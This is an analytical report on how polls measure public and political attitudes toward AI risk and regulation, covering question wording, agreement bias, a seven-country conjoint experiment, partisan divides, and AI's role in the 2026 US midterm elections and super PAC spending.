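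AIPI also asked people whether they agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Some 84 per cent agreed, but a person who accepted the risk and distrusted Congress could not answer accurately. Demand Progress's question on legal liability was more slanted. It paired the option of protecting companies from lawsuits with an example in which their AI helped someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and only 20 per cent chose that option.

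These faults are reasons to read a sponsor's questions carefully, but not to ignore its polls. AIPI published its full wording, and its own survey showed how quickly support for a ban collapses. Its lowest figure for federal oversight, 59 per cent for national security testing, is still a majority. Polls with no campaigning sponsor also produce figures close to 86 per cent, such as AP-NORC's eight in ten for human control, when they ask similarly easy questions.

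### Agreement bias, missing answers and margins of error

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them. Researchers call this agreement bias and can estimate it by putting opposite statements to the same people. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 2,519 adults in October 2025.

| Using AI in science and technology will... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
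|---|---|---|---|
| "make life better for the average person" | 45.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| "make life worse for the average person" | 34.9% | 30.4% | 34.6% |

The share agreeing with "better" was 45.4 per cent, while the share disagreeing with "worse" was 34.6 per cent. The two would be equal if everyone had answered consistently. Averaging them gives 40 per cent who expect life to get better, and the same calculation gives about 30 per cent who expect it to get worse. On these estimates, agreement bias would have added about five points to each "agree" figure. The true effect may be smaller, since someone could sincerely think AI will improve life in some ways and damage it in others.

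If agreement bias inflated AIPI's result by five points, 81 per cent would still favour an off switch, and if it inflated the result by 15 points, 71 per cent would. Such bias matters much more for a statement that 52 per cent of respondents agree with.

The averaged result also leans positive, unlike Roser's five surveys, probably because Eom and colleagues asked about AI in science and technology. In the Annenberg survey, 57 per cent expected AI to be good for medical research, but only 17 per cent expected it to be good for the country overall.

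Omitting a "don't know" option may also introduce error, because it pushes people without an opinion into one of the other answers. Pew often offers "not sure" for this reason. Eileen Yam of Pew told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose it on some AI questions.

The question about AI's pace gives a rough idea of how much leaving out a "not sure" option matters. In Pew's February survey, 16 per cent were not sure, while the three answers in AP-NORC's October survey add up to 99 per cent, leaving almost no one undecided. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly identical, at 63 per cent for Pew and 64 per cent for AP-NORC, so the missing option did not create that majority. "About right" drew 19 per cent in Pew's survey and 27 per cent in AP-NORC's, and "too slow" drew 2 and 8 per cent. If opinion was stable between the two surveys, undecided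 people who had no "not sure" option mostly chose one of those two answers.

The error that pollsters usually report is the margin of error, which covers the luck involved in interviewing one random sample instead of another. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1-p)/n)

For a simple random sample of 1,007 voters, the number AIPI polled, the 95 per cent margin of error on a share of 50 per cent is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or 3.1 points. AIPI reports 4.2 points, probably because it weighted its sample, which makes the results vary more. An unweighted random sample of about 540 people would have the same margin.

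Neither figure accounts for the effect of question wording. Changing the alternative offered to respondents shifted support for a ban in AIPI's polling by 42 points, ten times the published margin of error. The margin-of-error formula also assumes random selection, but AIPI used online panels that people had chosen to join, so non-response bias is a risk here too.

### An experiment in seven countries

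Americans seem to be more worried about AI than most other people. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, also from Ipsos, reports that 35 per cent of Americans thought AI's current impact on society was negative, 10 per cent thought it was positive, and a majority thought it was mixed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) cites a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future.

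Ratings are difficult to compare across countries because people in some countries rate everything higher. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reduced this problem by making people choose instead of rate. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

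Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features, and a computer set each one at random:

- its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it
- it would apply at either the national or the international level

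For each pair, respondents picked the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 to 7. This is called a conjoint experiment. Its advantage is that researchers can infer how much respondents value safety from how often they choose proposals that include it, without asking them directly.

A statistic called a marginal mean measures how often people chose proposals with a particular feature, such as a safety purpose, whatever else the proposals included. Because people always chose one proposal from each pair, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50 per cent. The marginal mean was about 56 per cent for safety and about 44 per cent for innovation, a gap of just over 12 points. The gaps for the other two features were about 3 points each, in favour of government over firms and international rules over national ones.

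The 12-point gap understates how strongly people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation. In about 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so choosing between them could not show a preference for safety. If the whole gap came from the remaining pairs, people picked safety over innovation in about 61 per cent of them, or about 65 per cent among Americans alone. Even the American figure is a weaker preference than the 73 to 23 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, perhaps because respondents had other features of the proposals to consider.

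The countries differed a lot. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and a minus sign means people leaned the other way. "Unclear" marks gaps that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (unclear) |
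| South Africa | 14.2 | -3.0 (unclear) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | -2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (unclear) | 1.6 (unclear) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (unclear) | 10.5 | -4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the evidence is good for only five. In India and China the gaps are in the same direction but fall just short of statistical significance with the survey weights, and are significant without them. Careless answers, which pull any gap towards zero, may also have affected India's result, since more than half of the respondents there failed a check that they were reading the questions. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for China, where only 31 per cent failed.

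The Chinese responses also show that support for regulation is a poor measure of concern about safety. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI "requires regulation", averaging 5.6 out of 7, yet they had the weakest preference for safety over innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among the elite group, and the preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. They had not planned this comparison in advance and describe no adjustment for country. The Indian and Chinese samples had unusually large shares of highly educated and high-income people, so the elite group may simply have contained more people from the two countries where safety mattered least.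 The elite respondents were also not politicians or officials.

The experiment offers only indirect evidence about alignment, because "AI harms" could mean job losses in the workplace or false arrests in policing. The description of AI in warfare came closest to loss of control, since it mentioned weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. The safety gap for warfare was 13.7 points, slightly larger than for work (12.1) or policing (11.8).

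### Whether people hold firm opinions

Sceptics doubt that these answers reflect real opinions. Most people rarely think about superintelligence, and people can answer a survey question they have never considered before. The Argument's poll supports this suspicion. In it, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only around 7 per cent of those who expected extinction (about 2 of the 27 points) treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than voters in general.

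Jain's title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A person can name only two issues, and may think politicians can do something about prices but nothing about extinction. Exit polls are a better test of how much AI matters when people vote. Still, if 27 per cent of voters firmly expected AI to kill everyone, more of them would surely have named it.

People new to the subject also change their opinions easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people taken before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a short talk and took questions from Kestin and the audience. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described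 experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so the study is weak evidence about the public. It does suggest that an hour of argument can change the answers of people new to the subject. Most of the public is new to it, and their answers might move just as far in the other direction after an hour of argument from an optimist.

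The best reply to the sceptics is that the answers form patterns, which random answers would not. In the seven-country experiment, people who considered AI risky chose safety more often than people who did not. Those who passed the attention check had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample. If careless clicking had produced these preferences, they would have been weaker in that group. Respondents did pick the proposal on the left 55.8 per cent of the time, a sign that some were not trying very hard. This did not create the preference for safety, because safety proposals appeared equally often on each side.

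Repeated polls also support the reply. Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent for four years, and several pollsters have found large majorities who think AI is moving too fast. But a steady total does not prove that individuals give the same answer each time. If 20 per cent of people switched from "concerned" to another answer each year and as many switched to it, the total would not change, even though many of the answers meant little.

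To rule this out, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question twice and count how many changed their answers. Pew could do this because it draws its respondents from a standing panel. The test would be most useful on specific policies such as a pause, where question wording has already changed the result so much.

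## How officials and the public differ, and why parties divide

Researchers seldom ask officials and the public the same question about AI, so the published figures rarely show whether the two groups disagree. They are more useful for comparing the parties. Among both officials and voters, Democrats and Republicans tend to have similar views on whether AI is risky but differ more on what the government should do about it.

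### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison between officials and citizens requires asking both groups the same question in the same period. The question matters because the alternatives it offers can change the answer. The period matters because opinions change. Local officials' support for regulating AI rose by 18 points in the year that ChatGPT appeared, so officials surveyed before its release and voters polled after it could look far apart even if they had always agreed. Readers also need to know who is in each sample, since "policymakers" may be mostly aides.

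Two polls from June 2025 show how much wording can affect poll results. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, asked 763 voters about a ten-year block on state AI laws, which they opposed by 55 per cent to 18, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). The *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) from TechNet, an association of technology executives, reports that 76 per cent of 2,065 registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development, while 24 per cent preferred to let states set their own.

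If officials held exactly the same opinions as the public, a researcher who asked officials the think tank's question and voters the executives' question would still find that 18 per cent of officials and 76 per cent of voters wanted national rules to prevail. The 58-point gap would come entirely from asking the two groups different questions.

The polls are easy to reconcile because their questions differed. One was about taking a power away from the states, while TechNet's was about a national policy, which 70 per cent of its respondents believed would still leave room for states to deal with local concerns. Many people who chose a national policy were therefore not choosing to block state laws.

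*New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of congressional aides favoured a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules. Neither June poll offered a combination, so these numbers do not show whether aides are more or less protective of state laws than voters are.

### State legislators before ChatGPT

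*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Many of its questions repeat, word for word, those in an earlier survey of the public. However, the paper does not print the public's answers beside the legislators', and instead uses the legislators' answers to compare the parties.

Only 129 offices replied, fewer than 2 per cent. They came from 44 states, but not from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators, and staff could answer for a member. The questions also date from an earlier period. They covered policing, hiring and self-driving cars, and none was about losing control of AI.

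Some 96 per cent of respondents said AI needed careful management, and 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating than to wait, with no significant difference by party. The parties disagreed more about particular uses of AI and about how formal regulation should be.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
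| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

The sample contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on a difference between them is roughly 18 points. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are too wide to be due to chance. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, but a real difference of 10 or 15 points could also have gone undetected. Jacobson and colleagues sometimes report agreement between the parties when the sample was too small to detect disagreement.

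The parties also differed over whom to trust. In ranking which groups to listen to on AI, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. They were also 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's own expertise. On ethical questions, though, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

Jacobson and colleagues then looked for the patterns that best summarised the answers of the 91 legislators who had completed twelve key questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to support for ethics and regulation, and had little relation to party. A weaker pattern, which accounted for 21 per cent, was related to party.

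### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and colleagues propose four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

- **The definition of the problem.** Legislators may describe it in terms the parties already dispute, such as racial bias.
- **The policy tool.** The remedy may be one that divides the parties on other subjects, such as a new duty on business.
- **The stakeholders.** The people who testify may be allies of one party.
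- **The policy subsystem.** This means the committees, interest groups and habitual arguments around an established subject, such as criminal justice. A bill that lands there can inherit an old quarrel.

AI touches many subjects, so backers of a bill have some freedom to present it as a matter of policing, education or government technology, whichever gives it the best chance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

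Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk assessment is their clearest example. Courts use risk assessment software to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that the software was free of bias, and its supporters warned of racial discrimination. Another representative denied that such bias existed. A defence lawyers' association said that the danger was theoretical and that the real unfairness was in the bail system, which the software would help replace.

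Supporters then changed their argument. Chaney stressed that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade body for bail insurers, told the committee that transparency was the most important part of the bill. A civil liberties group described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms to decide Medicaid benefits. This moved the discussion from crime to the government's use of technology and interested some earlier opponents. The bill narrowly cleared the committee. Legislators removed the requirement to prove the software was free of bias but kept the requirement to make its documents public. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

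The other cases came from Illinois and Colorado.

| Law | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants when AI assesses their video interviews, and get consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that let AI alone decide who gets an interview must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing for discrimination | Party lines |
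| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools must pause new purchases of facial recognition | Some Republicans in favour |

Illinois is the best evidence for the theory, because the state and the subject stayed the same while the problem and the tool changed. The two Colorado bills are harder to interpret. Insurers and chambers of commerce fought the 2021 bill, and no academic testified. In 2022 six academics supported the restrictions, the police chiefs' association favoured a pause and only two witnesses opposed the bill. The technology, the people affected and the definition of the problem also differed, so the comparison can't show which trigger mattered.

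In Idaho, commercial interest may have helped the bill pass as much as clever framing did. The software threatened the bail insurers' business, and Clayton played a central part in drafting the bill. Jacobson and colleagues conclude more generally that an industry disrupted by AI can persuade Republicans to support regulation. They acknowledge that they studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that failed because of partisan conflict.

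Their account suggests that alignment, a new problem not identified with either party, should attract support from both until somebody has to choose a remedy. The FRONTIER Act fits that expectation, because its lead sponsors from the two parties later disagreed over state laws. But one bill is weak evidence, and Jacobson and colleagues also warn that early agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that conceals deeper disagreement.

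### Whether voters follow party leaders

Party conflict among legislators may spread to voters through elite cues, which are signals from party leaders and other prominent people that voters use to form opinions. AI seems a likely subject for this because most people know little about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy to choose between three descriptions of how large language models work. Only 24 per cent chose correctly, fewer than random guessing would produce.

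The timing of changes in American opinion is consistent with cues. Polarization Research Lab (2024) found Republicans slightly more concerned about AI than Democrats in March 2024, and Pew's surveys had shown a similar difference since 2021. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, with 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures in Prorev News' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

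*Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, found that average Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. According to The Washington Times (2026), the parties held similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats had become more hostile and Republicans more favourable.

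Republicans may have followed Trump, who promoted AI and opposed many rules on it. Voters may instead trust AI more when their own party is in charge of it, whatever the party's leaders say. Pew Research Center (2025) found Republicans more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively, which fits either explanation.

Democrats had less guidance from their own side. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, declined to take a position on blocking state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). A poll a week earlier had found that most Democrats wanted states to keep the power to make such laws. They can't have taken that view from Jeffries, though some may have been reacting against Trump.

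That poll, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), also hints at what happens when a question mentions the parties. It included several questions about state AI laws.

| Question, in the order asked | Democrats siding with the states | Republicans siding with the states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| Should the defence bill block state AI laws? (Gives each party's position and argument) | 65% | 32% | 33 points |
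| Should states be able to add to a national standard? | 61% | 38% | 23 points |

Republicans favoured state laws by 47 per cent to 41 when the question named no party. After reading the two parties' arguments, they sided with their own party by 44 per cent to 32. This change is what we would expect if Republicans were taking cues from their party, but this was not an experiment. The second question also introduced new arguments and the defence bill, and everyone answered the questions in the same order.

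To test whether leaders influence opinion, an experiment would show everyone the same policy and randomly vary which leader appears to support it. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that randomly varies both the message about AI and its source, but the abstract gives no results. It covers racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, not alignment. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), voters read statements by well-known people with the names removed. About 44 per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Showing Hawley's name to a random half of the voters would have tested whether Republicans agreed more when they knew he had said it.

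The best evidence on cues from Trump comes from a study of other issues, *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope 2019). Because Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy, Barber and Pope were able to tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to move towards the position attributed to him. If the same is true of AI, a president who called for strict controls on advanced models could win over many Republican voters, and one who mocked the danger could reassure them.

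### Whether politicians follow voters

Voters can also influence politicians, but a politician needs a reason to follow them and a reasonably accurate idea of what they want.

Battiston and colleagues offer one explanation of why parties have been slow to take up AI. In late 2024 they showed some of their 11,418 respondents an invented political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered willingness to sign a petition on the subject by about 3 points. Opinion became less polarised, because the optimistic and pessimistic statements each had more effect on people who initially held the opposite view.

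These results would discourage a party that wants an issue to energise its supporters and separate them from its opponents. However, the results concern jobs, and fear of losing control of AI might have a different effect. The statements also did not name a party, so the experiment tested arguments rather than party cues.

Other research gives politicians more reason to try to divide voters over AI. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people's beliefs about AI's economic effects already tended to follow existing political divisions, which politicians could exploit. The two studies are compatible because voters may hold beliefs that a party could use to divide them, even if one short statement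 without a party label does not divide them.

Politicians are often wrong about what voters think. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it most. Broockman and Skovron suggest this may be because Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) found that senior congressional aides also misjudged constituents' opinions, and that aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information misjudged them more.

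Neither study was about AI, but politicians also hear from unrepresentative groups on AI. Fewer than 1 per cent of citizens took part in official consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025). It is hard to predict the direction of any resulting error in how politicians judge public opinion. Senators who rely on industry witnesses may underestimate public support for regulation, while British MPs who receive emails organised by ControlAI may overestimate how many constituents fear superintelligence.

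Researchers could measure how accurately representatives judge their voters' views on AI, district by district. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) describes surveys of between 400 and 592 people in each of 28 competitive congressional districts. In Colorado's 8th, 80 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans supported a new federal agency for AI, and the same shares wanted AI programs to pass a government-designed test before release, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). If the district's representative opposed testing, asking them to guess those figures would show whether they knew that most of their voters disagreed.

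### Whether Congress is more divided than voters

Many voters in both parties fear AI. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought in April 2025 that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports that most people in both parties told AP-NORC in October 2026 that it was important for the government to keep AI under human control.

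Voters are more divided over some of the remedies. Six in ten Democrats want the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans want it to act alone, according to Fox News (2026). That disagreement would matter for any treaty on superintelligence. Georgia's Democrats were also more likely than its Republicans to oppose building more data centres, by 79 per cent to 47 per cent, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

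| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | Fox News | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Worried that the government will regulate AI too little | Demand Progress | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| The government should regulate AI strictly | Eichen and colleagues | 66% | 54% | 12 points |
| The government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
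| AI is developing too fast | Daily Sabah | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
| Worried that the government will regulate business too little | Demand Progress | 65% | 25% | 40 points |

The last row isn't about AI, but it shows that AI is an exception for Republicans who normally worry about too much regulation. Eichen and colleagues go further and say that party has no significant effect on support for regulating AI after adjusting for other characteristics. But those characteristics include ideology, which overlaps so heavily with party in the United States that adjusting for it removes much of the difference between the parties. The unadjusted gap of 12 points better describes how the parties differ.

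Congress may be no more divided over AI than the public is. Among the members NOTUS labelled, the share critical of AI was about 45 points higher for Democrats than for Republicans, a far wider gap than the public's. But if none of the unlabelled members is critical, the gap falls to 25 points, about as wide as the public's gap on the pace of AI. Democratic and Republican local officials were 16 points apart in 2023 on whether the government should regulate AI, well within the range of party gaps among voters.

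There are still good reasons to expect a wider gap in Congress. Members have to take positions on particular remedies, where the parties differ most, and they answer to party leaders. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump's actions against state regulation divided the parties on AI, even though voters overwhelmingly wanted more regulation. Personal experience with AI may also contribute. Axios reported that 69 per cent of Republican policymakers used AI daily, compared with 57 per cent of Democrats, although people who already like AI are also more likely to use it.

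On alignment itself, the most striking difference may be between Republican voters and Republican members of Congress. More than half of the Republican voters surveyed by Eichen and colleagues said AI would threaten humanity's future, but few of the party's members of Congress have said anything as strong in public. A confidential survey could help show whether those members disagree with their voters or agree but don't say so publicly.

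## AI as an election issue

Republican members of Congress can express less concern about AI than their voters feel if those voters will support them anyway, and most did in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their party's candidates. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the same elections, some after campaigning against data centres. The exit polls show that many voters were thinking about AI, but not that it decided many votes, and they provide almost no evidence about voters' views on alignment.

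### How pollsters measure what matters to voters

Pollsters have several ways to measure how much an issue matters to voters in an election, and the results for AI differ greatly. The first two rows below come from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, and the last from CNN's exit poll results.

| What voters had to do | Poll | Result for "AI and data centres" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most important issue in their vote for Congress | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
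| Rank 11 issues | Gallup | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| Rate each issue separately | Exit poll, November | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |

A voter who considers corruption, prices and AI all crucial can name only one as the most important issue, and will probably choose prices. That question can therefore understate concern about AI, while separate ratings can overstate it because voters can call as many issues crucial as they like. In a CBS News (2026) poll, about nine in ten respondents said corruption was at least a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. By comparison, 56 per cent for AI and data centres is low.

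None of these questions measures whether an issue changed anyone's vote. A simple model of a choice between candidates A and B shows why:

preference for A = sum of (w × d) over all issues

Here w is how much the voter cares about an issue, and d is how much closer A is than B to the voter's view of it. If B is closer, d is negative. The voter below is invented.

| Issue | w | d | w × d |
|---|---|---|---|
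| Economy | 10 | -2 | -20 |
| AI | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | | | -8 |

The total is negative, so this voter chooses B despite preferring A on AI and caring quite a lot about the issue. The voter could truthfully tell an exit pollster that AI was a major factor, but AI would have changed the vote only if its weight had been above 6.7.

If d is zero, the issue doesn't affect a voter's choice, however much the voter cares about it. d is zero when both candidates take the same side. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios, so opponents of data centres had less reason to vote against him. d is also zero when voters trust neither side. In the exit poll, 43 per cent of respondents said they trusted neither party on AI.

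Voters' opinions have much more effect when a ballot measure covers a single issue. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state measures on the same day. Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A Republican could still vote against a data centre and for a Republican senator on the same ballot.

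### What the November exit polls found

CNN, CBS and NBC all reported exit poll results from the same survey. The research firm SSRS conducted it for seven news organisations, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*. CNN and CBS both report that over half of voters considered AI and data centres a major factor, but this is a single finding.

The broadcasters' figures don't always match. CNN reported that 57 per cent of voters thought AI would mostly hurt society, but NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts the share at two-thirds, citing NBC. One broadcaster may have used early results, or left out people who gave no clear answer. The lower figure seems more reliable, since Cato gives 58 per cent for Ohio, 56 for Texas and 55 for Mississippi.

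The survey was to include about 75,000 interviews before election day and 25,000 at polling places, but SSRS did not choose everyone at random. Verasight (2026), which runs an online survey panel, reports that it supplied 52,414 interviews, roughly half the planned total. Some members of its panel joined through internet advertising, according to the Associated Press. People who sign up for online surveys may feel differently about technology from other voters, and weighting may not fully correct for this.

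The question combined AI with data centres, which is its most serious limitation for studying alignment. A voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of human extinction could both have answered "crucial". CBS's polling earlier in the year found that people had doubts about local data centres largely because of their perceived effects on the environment and resources. The question about harm to society does not isolate alignment either. The pollsters could have separated the two concerns by asking a random half of the sample about data centres and the other half about losing control of AI.

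Issues other than AI explain the overall result well. Economic discontent helped Trump win in 2024 and hurt the Republicans in 2026, according to CBS News (2026). Trump's approval was 38 per cent in the early exit polls. The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that the war in Iran had angered voters.

### Two readings of the result

Some Democrats treated the result as a mandate to act on AI. Greg Casar, who had proposed the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes him and names several winners who had used voters' unease about data centres, including Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate from Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas.

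Those victories are weak evidence that the issue won votes. Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas, so Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres. A better test would compare Hinojosa's vote share with the vote shares of Texas Democrats who said little about data centres.

Cato is more cautious, answering "maybe" to the question of whether AI played a role in how people voted. It accepts that AI was a factor for many voters but does not consider it a defining issue, noting that AI came last among the factors in several of NBC's exit polls. Cato has a reason to play down the backlash because it opposes a national ban on data centres, but the figures support its main point.

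AI could still have had an effect despite those figures. In a race that a Republican would otherwise win by 51 per cent to 49, the Democrat wins if just over 1 per cent of voters switch. Some of those voters might care most about prices and still switch because of a data centre. Cato also notes that people who rated AI and data centres as crucial or major were more likely to vote for Democrats. AI may have attracted some of them to the party, but others may already have been Democrats who rated the issue highly because their candidate kept raising it.

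### The two funding networks

The AI industry and its critics also spent money to influence the elections, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First followed some months later to oppose it. Their stated aims below come from WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit.

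| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Stated aim | A national approach to AI rules, and the defeat of policies that "stifle innovation" | Stronger safeguards, and no block on state laws without adequate federal ones |
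| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

Each network has a Democratic and a Republican arm, so it can support friendly candidates in both parties. Citation Needed's *Networks* reports that two former members of Congress, one from each party, lead Public First's arms. Both arms sit under Public First Action, the non-profit that sent candidates a questionnaire. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for other work can free up money for campaigns.

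The spending totals depend on what they include. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* uses federal filings and counts $37.3 million spent for or against candidates in 50 races. That is about $17 million less than NDTV Profit's figure, which probably includes state elections and general advertising.

The networks' policies are also closer than one might expect from rivals. Both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, accepts that federal rules could displace state laws if comprehensive enough. A victory for either side's candidates is therefore weak evidence of whether voters want stricter control of advanced AI.

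### Why win rates overstate influence

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, but a group can achieve a rate like that without changing any results. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance should expect 38 wins among the 40 and four among the eight, even if its money has no effect. That is 42 wins out of 48, or 88 per cent.

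Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network and the model for Leading the Future, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

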